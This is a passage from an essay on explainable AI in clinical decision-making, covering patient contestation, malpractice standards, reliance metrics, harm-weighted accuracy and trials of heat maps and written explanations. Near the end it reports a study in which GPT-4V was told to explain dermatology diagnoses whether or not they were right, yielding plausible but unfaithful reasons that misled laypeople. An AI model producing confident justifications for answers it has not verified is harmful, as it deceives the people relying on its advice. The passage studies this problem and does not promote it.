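Ploug and Holm also distinguish contesting a decision from asking for an explanation of it. A patient who believes a decision is wrong wants to be able to change it, which may sometimes require a right to a second opinion. Ploug and Holm think an explanation produced by software will rarely affect the patient's grounds for objecting. But an explanation that lists reasons the model did not use could misdirect the patient, who might disprove one of them without changing the recommendation. A hospital that invites patients to dispute a system's reasons therefore needs those reasons to be the ones the model used.

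In an emergency, the challenge usually has to wait. The man may be confused and his daughter an hour away, and nobody should delay his treatment to debate the decision. But staff constantly adjust a norepinephrine drip, so if his daughter mentioned his weight that evening, the doctor could still give the missing fluid and reduce the drug. If a surgeon had removed an organ on a system's advice, the family could only complain. Any statutory right to an explanation would depend on the country and the kind of decision, and would probably help the family only after the event.

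### What patients and clinicians ask for

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals in which participants worked out what they would require of medical AI. When they sorted possible requirements by importance, 84% said the ability to request human review of an automated decision was essential. The next highest, at 68% each, were an explanation of the factors behind the decision, documentation of the training data, and a statement of the model's confidence.

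The participants wanted more transparency as the AI came closer to determining treatment. On a ten-point scale, the minimum they would accept averaged about 6.5 for a public information tool and more than 7.7 for a tool that influences treatment. A short briefing on what explanation methods can and can't do made no detectable difference. The participants were volunteers at one hospital, and only six of the 31 people on the panel were patients, carers or parents, so the results mostly reflect the views of hospital staff and students.

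A larger American survey also found that patients want a doctor to have the final say. In *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, Thompson (2026) reports that 56% of patients would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change them, but only 9% would want AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. Doctors underestimated this conditional acceptance. Only 36% expected most of their patients to be comfortable with AI-driven decisions.

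*The algorithm will see you now?* (University of Michigan, 2026) describes a study in which the presence of a clinician also made people more likely to trust and choose medical AI, as did better performance, representative data and FDA approval. Most of these factors concern the system and the people around it, roughly as Ploug and Holm would predict. However, the surveys measure comfort, and a doctor's power to overrule the AI protects patients only if the doctor can tell when to use it.

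Patients and doctors may also prefer different kinds of explanation. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients responded to clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of what led to a result (causal) and of the process behind it (mechanistic). But those in the patient role were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning than the physicians were.

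A student thesis from the University of Twente, *Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used a case of low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. Patients preferred long mechanistic explanations, while doctors preferred brief causal ones. When asked open questions, patients wanted to understand their illness and treatment options, while doctors were more interested in background knowledge and other possible diseases. Explaining only the model to patients would leave out much of what they asked about.

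A preference for counterfactual explanations could help patients contest decisions, because patients can see from a counterfactual which measurement to question. But a patient's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of whether they could find a mistake.

The explanations doctors ask for may not protect them either. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians rated a box around the suspicious area, combined with a written report, above the other formats. Yet across all the formats tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Some clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted explanations that fitted the way they already thought about a case. A doctor could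 easily repeat such an explanation to a colleague, but it might not help her notice when she and the AI were both wrong.

### Whether AI should have to explain more than doctors do

Doctors can't fully explain their own decisions. They often rely on rules of thumb, and Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, note that doctors sometimes have to fall back on intuition. Their explanations may then be partly a story constructed afterwards to fit the decision to a valid line of reasoning. A senior doctor who says she chose norepinephrine because of a patient's lactate may have decided at the door, when she saw how grey he looked. If her colleagues accept her explanation, it may seem unfair to demand a complete one from software.

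Zerilli, Knott and colleagues made this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They worry that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. When a person justifies an action, she mentions her beliefs and aims, such as wanting to raise the man's blood pressure without flooding his lungs, and nobody expects her to describe her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithms should work at the same level and not try to describe the machinery.

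Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel propose a relative standard for medicine in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making* (2022). The benchmark for AI would be the explanations we already accept from physicians, not an idealised diagnosis in which every step is explicit. They would shift attention to whether regulators can certify the system and whether doctors can interpret its output.

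In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh argue for a double standard in some situations, where algorithms should be more transparent than people, with consequences for areas such as automated transport. Medicine may include such situations too. A doctor with a bad habit harms her own patients, whereas an AI system whose output depends on the type of X-ray machine used could mislead doctors at every hospital that buys the system. Colleagues also know the mistakes doctors usually make and can watch for them, but few would think to ask whether the type of X-ray machine had affected a treatment decision.

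An engineer can also learn more about how software reaches a decision by running it a thousand times with one input changed, which nobody can do with a doctor's mind. A doctor's imperfect explanations are more acceptable partly because she can lose her licence, her colleagues know her work and her patient can ask her another question. Certification could provide some of this for an AI system, as Kempt and colleagues hope, but it wouldn't let the daughter ask a follow-up question.

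Equal treatment may also require more of AI than its supporters expect. If a colleague told the doctor to start norepinephrine and refused to say why, she would ask again. She would expect him to explain why the drug was better than fluid for this man, even if his answer was brief and partly reconstructed. The list of main factors doesn't explain that, so the explanation in the sepsis case falls short even by the standard doctors apply to one another. The argument against a double standard is a persuasive reply to demands for a full account of the model, but a much weaker defense of giving only a list of factors or no explanation at all.

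Informed consent shows more precisely what medicine already requires of doctors. As Menon and colleagues describe the American guidelines, a physician should explain the risks and benefits of a treatment in simple language, offer alternatives and invite questions, and the patient may refuse. She doesn't have to explain how she arrived at her recommendation. Menon and colleagues infer that explanations of AI can be selective and can differ between audiences. They also think that explaining a decision may have value in itself, because it recognises the dignity of the person affected. That would be a reason to talk to the daughter even if nothing she said could change the treatment. But they warn that rules can lead people to do only the minimum required, and a hospital could easily add a paragraph about AI to a consent form that few patients read.

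### The reasonable clinician

McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, argue that a doctor can justify her decision without explaining the model. They base this on malpractice law, under which a doctor is at fault if she fails to meet the standard of care and harm results. Courts determine that standard by considering what a similar physician with similar resources would have done in the same circumstances, so a decision can be reasonable even if it turns out badly.

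On their account, reasonable decisions have always been based on all the available evidence about the patient, and an AI prediction is one part of that evidence. In one example, a system predicts that two patients are equally ready to go home. One lives in the city centre, has private insurance and could easily come back. The other lives in a rural area, is underinsured and tends not to seek care when he needs it. If the prediction is wrong, the second patient is in much more danger, and a court might expect the doctor to have considered that. The doctor would not have learned where he lived, or what that meant for him, from an explanation of the prediction.

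In another example, a physician enters a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT to look for possible causes. McCradden and Stedman compare accepting the answer as definite to clicking on a random search result and treating it as the diagnosis. They suggest that the physician consider whether a similar doctor without ChatGPT would find the proposed decision reasonable.

The doctor in the sepsis case could follow this advice. She could examine the man, see on an ultrasound that his lungs were filling with fluid, and write that she chose norepinephrine because more fluid might worsen his breathing. A colleague, his daughter or a judge could assess that reason without knowing how the system had reached the same conclusion.

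Physicians seem to think about legal risk in much the same way. The ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) regarded their own clinical judgement as the best way to protect both patients and themselves, though they were unsure how AI might change this.

The argument works best when the doctor could have defended the treatment anyway. In the original case, she would have tried more fluid first, but the system's output led her to choose the other treatment. If she may follow advice only when it would be reasonable without the AI, the system can remind her of a sensible option or help her choose between two, but it can't justify a treatment that her colleagues would consider odd. Yet a system that is more accurate than doctors would be most valuable when its recommendations differed from theirs. To defend following such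 a recommendation, she would need either good trial evidence or an explanation that gave her a medical reason. McCradden and Stedman allow that courts may eventually establish a standard of care for using a particular AI tool, which would make her decision easier to defend.

She also needs to know something about the model to weigh its output against the rest of the evidence. Suppose that after examining the man she considers norepinephrine and fluid equally likely to be the better choice, so the odds are 1. Suppose also that the system recommends norepinephrine four times as often when it is the better choice as when it isn't. If the recommendation is independent of everything she has already considered, then

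odds after the recommendation = 1 × 4 = 4

and the probability that norepinephrine is better rises from 50% to 80%. But if the system relied entirely on the blood pressure and lactate that she had already taken into account, its recommendation adds nothing and the probability stays at 50%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A faithful explanation could help her place it, for instance by showing that the recommendation depended on a gradual change over six hours that she had missed.

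McCradden and Stedman doubt that current methods can reliably explain a prediction about one patient. If they are right, the doctor should probably assume that the system used much of the same evidence she did, and give its output less weight. She would avoid counting that evidence twice, but if the system had noticed something new, she would lose some of the benefit.

Das's *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials* relays an Axios report that physicians who reject AI recommendations could be more likely to lose malpractice cases. The evidence comes from simulated trials, and real courts may decide differently. If real courts do the same, a doctor could find it legally safer to follow advice she believed was wrong, and the standard would protect patients less than McCradden and Stedman intend.

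Reasonableness also helps the doctor more than the patient. A malpractice case comes after the harm, and the family can't challenge the software's part in a decision if they don't know about it. McCradden and Stedman want clinicians to document their reasons thoroughly, which would help if the notes mentioned the AI. But participants in Geneva rejected a proposal to record the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan. It was one of only two measures they rejected out of the 151 they evaluated.

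A doctor can write a thorough note for a poor decision. If the sepsis system had recommended norepinephrine because of the portable X-ray machine, the doctor could still have truthfully cited the patient's blood pressure, his lactate and the fluid in his lungs in her note. A court might well find that she had acted reasonably, even though the patient might have done better with another half-litre of fluid.

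## The view that an explanation must improve decisions

Under the fifth standard, an explanation is good enough if people make better decisions with it than they would with the AI's recommendation alone, regardless of how well the doctor can defend those decisions afterwards.

To test this, a researcher could give similar doctors the same advice about the same patients, show a randomly chosen half of them the explanation as well, and count the good decisions in each group. The explanation would meet the standard if the doctors who saw it made better decisions, even if it were unfaithful or they found it unconvincing.

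### Two rates of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance by asking people to decide twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. If the person and the AI agree from the start, the case shows little about reliance, because the person would probably have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out and calculate two rates from the rest:

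relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice / times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer / times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Someone who always knew when to believe the AI would score 1 on both.

In a test of the measures, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was right for half of the reviews. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the model.

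| | Advice alone | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in the first row was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in the second could easily be due to chance. The highlighting seems to have helped people accept good advice but not resist bad advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so the participants had little knowledge of their own to judge the advice by.

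Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice may also make them cling to their first answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions don't include this step. A doctor may see the recommendation as soon as she opens the patient's record. Researchers can then record only how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. These rates can't show whether a doctor who followed wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. But if researchers randomly assign who sees the explanation, the two groups should contain about the same number of doctors who would have made the mistake alone, so a difference between the groups is still informative.

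Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main ways of assessing it and finds little research on whether they are valid across fields.

### When the doctor and the AI do better together

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 70 of 100 patients and the AI is right about 80. Both are right about 60 patients, only the AI is right about 20, only the doctor about 10, and both are wrong about the other 10.

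If the doctor responded to disagreement as people with highlighted words did in the hotel experiment, she would switch to right advice for about 8 of the 20 patients and keep her own right answer for about 7 of the 10:

right decisions = 60 + 8 + 7 = 75

She would do better than she could alone but worse than the AI. To beat the AI, the right answers she keeps have to outnumber the right advice she rejects, but she keeps 7 and rejects 12. Schemmer and colleagues' definition of complementary performance requires this, and also that the right advice she accepts outnumber the right answers she gives up, which it does by 8 to 3.

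If she had matched the rates of the people who saw only the advice, she would have been right about 73 patients. The explanation would therefore meet the fifth standard, because 75 is better than 73, even though the hospital would get more right answers by letting the AI decide. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) says it is naive to believe that a person meaningfully oversees an AI if explanations merely lead her to trust it blindly. A hospital might still want a doctor to decide, so that someone can answer to the family, but it could not claim that her involvement made the decisions more accurate.

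### Higher accuracy can come with more harm

For a decision with two options, Schoeffer and colleagues count the final decision as right when a person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of right advice that people follow, and b the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but mistakes in medicine seldom do equal harm. Suppose that an emergency department has a system that advises whether patients with an infection can go home. A doctor who follows wrong advice to discharge a patient sends home someone who needs treatment. A doctor who rejects right advice keeps someone in hospital unnecessarily. If the unnecessary stay counts as 1 unit of harm and the mistaken discharge as c units, then

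harm per patient = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b × c.

An explanation changes a by some amount, Δa, and b by another, Δb. It reduces harm when

p × Δa > (1 − p) × c × Δb.

The left side is the harm avoided because doctors accept more correct advice, and the right side is the harm added because they accept more wrong advice.

The table compares two invented explanations for 100 patients whom the system advises sending home. The advice is right for 80 of them, and c is 5. The persuasive explanation makes doctors follow the advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. The discriminating explanation helps them tell right advice from wrong.

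| | No explanation | Persuasive | Discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (a) | 80% | 90% | 82% |
| Wrong advice followed (b) | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| All advice followed | 72% | 86% | 69.6% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 78% | 81.6% |
| Unnecessary stays | 16 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Mistaken discharges | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Total harm | 56 | 78 | 34.4 |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy because it prevents eight unnecessary stays and causes only six more mistaken discharges. But it does more harm than no explanation if a mistaken discharge is more than 1.33 times as bad as an unnecessary stay. The discriminating explanation does the least harm, although doctors who see it follow the advice least often. A hospital that chose an explanation by how often doctors followed the advice would therefore choose the worst one.

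For patients whom the system advises admitting, the harms are reversed. Following wrong advice leads to an unnecessary stay, and rejecting right advice sends a sick person home, so c is one fifth. If all the percentages stayed the same and each mistaken discharge counted as 1, total harm would be 17.6 with no explanation, 15.2 with the discriminating explanation and 10.8 with the persuasive one, so the persuasive explanation would be the best choice. The hospital may therefore need to assess an explanation separately for each kind of advice the system gives.

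Schoeffer and colleagues show that two explanations can improve people's accuracy equally while leading them to rely on the AI very differently. In one of their examples, an AI is right 70% of the time, and each explanation raises people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one explanation, people follow 30 of 100 recommendations, all of them right. With the other, they follow 90, including all 30 that are wrong.

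They also show that people who can't tell right advice from wrong will become more accurate by following more of it, as long as the AI is better than chance. If the AI is right 80% of the time, following an extra 10% of its recommendations adds six percentage points to their accuracy. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped anyone judge the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the two effects by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task. Part of people's shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the rest comes from failing to tell when they should follow it.

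Replacing all these figures with one number can hide poor decisions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. In the emergency department example, this ratio is 2 with no explanation, about 1.3 with the persuasive explanation and 4.1 with the discriminating one, which ranks the three correctly when the advice is to discharge. But a doctor who followed 10% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice would have a ratio of 10 and be right about only 28 patients in 100.

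The same trade-off has appeared in some real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to right advice more often when explanations included examples than when they listed only the important features. But with examples, they kept their own right answers less often than people who had no explanation. Each difference could plausibly have been anywhere from about one percentage point or less to more than 20. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on p and c, which vary by task.

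In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper cautions against taking the small gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

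### Being able to check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In their clearest example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can quickly check whether the path goes through a wall. Similarly, someone who asks where Einstein was born can check the answer if the AI highlights the relevant sentence in a source she trusts.

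The same kind of highlighting is much less useful for judging whether a film review is positive. In another of their examples, the AI wrongly calls a review positive and highlights the writer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Someone who read only the highlighted words would be reassured that the AI was right.

An AI can also be right for a bad reason. A person who notices the bad reason may reject a good answer, and even if she suspects the answer is right, she has to solve the problem herself to find out. If the screen showed that the sepsis recommendation depended on the X-ray machine, the doctor would know not to rely on it, but she still would not know whether the man needed norepinephrine or more fluid.

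Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence score.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the studies had reported their results. They also list the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues as a failure to achieve complementary performance, but that study had no known right answers, so it couldn't have shown such a failure.

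Faithfulness matters much less on this view than on the second standard. Fok and Weld observe that people often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. The justification doesn't describe how they got the answer, but someone else may still be able to use it to check the answer.

Verification is harder when the AI claims that one option is better than the others. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, in which the AI recommends the nearest. They predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help the person verify this, but that drawing only the path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the way to the other two. The doctor in the sepsis case has a similar problem, since she wants to know whether norepinephrine is better than fluid. An explanation that compared the two would be closer to what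 she needs, but she could not check what would happen to the patient on each treatment the way she could check a path through a maze.

Research on human groups suggests a similar limit. When a puzzle has a solution that people can demonstrate, a group needs only one member to find it, provided the others know enough to recognise it once she explains. Fok and Weld contrast such puzzles with predicting reoffending or assessing loan applications, where there may be nothing to demonstrate.

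### Whether checking is worth the effort

People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking the AI or doing the task themselves against the ease of accepting its answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier. This could explain why so many experiments found no benefit. For example, if an AI answers a question about a passage and gives a written argument, reading the argument may take about as much effort as reading the passage.

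They tested the theory in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall.

- On small and medium mazes, a highlighted path did not detectably reduce over-reliance. On the largest, which were 50 squares by 50, it did, and an exploratory analysis found that accuracy also rose.
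- Written directions, such as "left, up, right", led to more over-reliance than a highlighted path. They seemed to be no better than having no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.
- People gave up more pay to have a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

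These results fit the theory well, but a careful person could always use the explanations tested to find the AI's mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP charts, the kind the Sepsis ImmunoScore uses, do not necessarily show whether a prediction is true. If an explanation can't show whether the AI is right, making it easier to read may not help.

The theory also has an awkward consequence for very accurate systems. Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to check a recommendation. If the system is wrong one time in five, she finds a mistake, on average, for every ten minutes of checking. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, she needs more than three hours to find one. She may well stop checking, even though each mistake she misses does as much harm as before.

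Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that high stakes could discourage people from relying on the AI, as the larger payments did. But *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found no significant change in either of the two rates that Schemmer and colleagues defined when the stakes were higher. People with more at stake took longer to decide and, if anything, deferred to wrong advice more often. So it seems unsafe to assume that doctors will check advice carefully just because a patient's life depends on it.

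Reading an explanation is also different from looking at the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations more often tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence more often tended to report relying on the AI less. These were only correlations, and the one for explanations was small. Looking at the evidence may have made people more cautious, or cautious people may have looked at it more.

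### Decisions with no known right answer

Nobody can calculate a or b without knowing which advice was right, so these measures can't be used in a case like the choice between norepinephrine and fluid. Sometimes there may be no single right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and it also applies to medical decisions that depend on what the patient values.

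Even a known outcome can be misleading about a single decision. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical details, whom the AI rates as likely to repay. One repays and the other defaults. If reliance is appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right, the lender relied on the AI appropriately for the first applicant but not for the second, though she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows an AI that is expected to do better than she would on that case. This standard is fairer to the person deciding, but applying it still requires past cases with known outcomes to estimate how well she and the AI usually do.

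A hospital could avoid judging individual decisions by showing explanations to randomly chosen doctors and comparing how their patients fare. The trial might have to be enormous. Suppose that 30% of patients die, that the explanation changes the treatment of one patient in 20, and that each change lowers that patient's risk of death by five percentage points. Overall mortality would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, the hospital would need approximately

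patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.0025² = 527,000.

That is more than a million patients in total, about ten times as many as in the Swedish breast-screening trial. For most explanations, researchers will have to use written cases or old scans with known answers, even though doctors may behave differently with real patients.

### The same explanation can help one doctor and mislead another

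An explanation's effect also depends on how much its readers already rely on the AI. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite evidence that novices tend to over-rely on AI because they are worse at spotting its errors, while experts may under-rely on it. They also cite controlled studies of AI second opinions in which rejecting correct advice was the more common failure.

A sceptical doctor in the emergency department might follow only 50% of right advice to discharge patients and 10% of wrong advice. With c at 5, the harm per 100 patients is 50. A persuasive explanation that raised the two rates to 80% and 20% would reduce the harm to 36, whereas persuasion did more harm than good among the more trusting doctors in the earlier example. A study of junior doctors could therefore give the wrong answer for their senior colleagues, and even the right answer might change after doctors had used the system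 for a year.

How good a decision is also depends on what the doctor does after she rejects the advice. Fok and Weld imagine two people who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them recognise every correct answer, and they solve the rest themselves. One is right 80% of the time alone and the other 50%, so their final accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

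0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

If two people rely on the AI equally well but one makes far better decisions, training might help the other more than a better explanation would.

### What the patient is owed

Suppose a very large trial found that explanations made no difference to how well doctors treated sepsis. Under the fifth standard, the hospital could remove them. The daughter of the man with pneumonia would then lose her chance to see that the system had his weight wrong. She could reasonably object that the trial measured the quality of doctors' decisions, not what the hospital owed her father. Similarly, the participants in Geneva who thought it essential to be able to request human review might want that option even if a review seldom changed the decision.

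Fok and Weld limit their argument to people making individual decisions with AI advice. They accept that explanations may be more useful for other purposes, such as finding faults in a model or showing that an organisation has followed the law. An explanation that fails the fifth standard might still be worth keeping for one of those purposes.

A false explanation could also meet the standard, as the highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system would. A doctor could use the highlighting as a warning without believing that it explained the system's decision. But if an explanation gave her false reasons that happened to lead to better treatment, and she repeated them to the family, she would mislead them about why the patient had received the drug.

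## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

Several trials have tested how clinicians use AI advice with and without explanations, the comparison the fifth standard requires. Their results vary considerably, and few clearly show that explanations led clinicians to rely on the advice more appropriately.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* found 34 studies that measured the effect of explanations on decision-making. The effect was positive in 23, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one. Only six studies in the review measured safety; two reported a benefit and two reported harm. Some of the positive effects on decision-making may have come from clinicians agreeing more readily with an AI that was usually right. We need separate results for right and wrong advice to learn whether explanations help clinicians tell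 the two apart.

### Deliberately biased advice

One argument for faithful explanations is that they can expose a fault in a model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with deliberately faulty models. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine vignettes (short written cases) about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

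Two of the cases had no AI advice, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own. In others, the advice came from either a standard model or a biased one. One biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 saw only the predictions. The explanations were heat maps on the patient's chest X-ray.

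Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each kind of advice.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The clinicians did slightly better with heat maps in both rows, but the improvement of about two points with the biased models was not statistically significant. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the trial as showing that explanations did not mitigate the harm from biased predictions. That is slightly too strong, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, which would have undone more than half the harm. Still, the heat maps should have given clinicians a chance to notice that a biased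 model was relying on the wrong thing, and most seem to have missed this or not known how to interpret it.

### Treatment advice with no known right answer

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied a decision much closer to the one in the sepsis case. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to each prescribe hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients with sepsis, presented on a computer. For some patients the doctors had no help. For others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's recommendation, or that recommendation with a list of the factors that had influenced it most. The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, the same system that Sivaraman and colleagues used.

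The AI's recommendation alone moved the average fluid dose by 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without help, compared with 85 ml an hour when the recommendation came with an explanation. The vasopressor dose moved by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram a minute with or without the explanation. So the AI clearly influenced prescriptions, but the explanation did not detectably add to its influence.

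The doctors also gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness, with trainees averaging 2.2 on a five-point scale and senior doctors 2.0. But these ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about which explanations they found useful might therefore learn very little about how the explanations affected their prescribing.

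Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the missing effect. The recommendation alone may have persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion. Doctors making many tiring decisions in a row may have settled early into a habit of using or ignoring the explanations. Several doctors also commented that the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible. This is a problem for designers, because an AI that has found a pattern unknown to doctors will tend to give explanations they find odd.

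Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the trial shows how far doctors moved towards the AI's recommendation but not whether they should have. Explanations could have made them follow good advice more and bad advice less while hardly changing the average shift. Nagendran and colleagues cite one study that tested bad treatment advice. Its participants used a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, and explanations did not protect them from recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made poor.

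### Written reasons and the public

The explanations in these two trials were pictures and lists. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also tested explanations in ordinary prose. *Nature Medicine* published the final article in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which repeats the preprint's main findings.

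The preprint describes two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without the AI, which was correct on ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging without the AI.

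| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People who read written reasons for the predictions gained the most from right predictions and lost the most from wrong ones. Their extra loss compared with people who saw only the prediction was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the overall differences between the four groups were not.

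These figures fit the condition from the previous section, that an explanation reduces harm when

p × Δa > (1 − p) × c × Δb.

Here c is again how much worse it is to follow wrong advice than to reject right advice. With only two possible answers, someone who rejects wrong advice must be right, so the table gives Δa and Δb. Written reasons raised the following of right advice by 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points and of wrong advice by 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points. The AI was right ten times out of 12, so

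benefit = 0.833 × 4.8 = 4.0

harm = 0.167 × 6.5 × c = 1.08 × c.

The written reasons therefore did more good than harm only if following wrong advice is less than about 3.7 times as bad as not following right advice. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the reasons would be worth having whenever the AI was right more than 58% of the time. If following wrong advice were five times as bad, the AI would have to be right more than 87% of the time, and it was right only 83% of the time. These thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them are uncertain.

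As with advice to discharge or admit patients, c depends on the AI's answer. If the answer is "harmless", c is surely far above 3.7, because a mistake could leave a cancer untreated, so written reasons would do harm. Extra persuasion is probably helpful when the answer is "melanoma". The published figures combine the two kinds of advice, so they don't show whether the written reasons would have been good for these people's health.

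Across all the groups, AI assistance raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by 6.1 points overall. Half the photographs showed harmless moles, so accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about one point. Most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms, which would spare people worry and appointments, but the main reason to want help is to catch melanomas.

The written explanations misled people partly because of how Xu and colleagues produced them. One model diagnosed the photograph. The researchers then gave the photograph and the diagnosis to a separate language model that could read images, OpenAI's GPT-4V, and told it to explain the diagnosis, whether or not it was right. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation included the observation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This sounded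 plausible because asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma.

Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely described signs that were absent from the photograph. More often they cited a real criterion that the photograph met only partly or unclearly, which a layperson would find hard to catch. People also seemed to be influenced more by having a written explanation than by how good it was. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations, and among those they rated poor, written reasons for right predictions helped people 11.7 points more than heat maps did. When the AI was wrong, people who read written reasons were also worse at knowing when to doubt their own answers.

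### Physicians with little to lose

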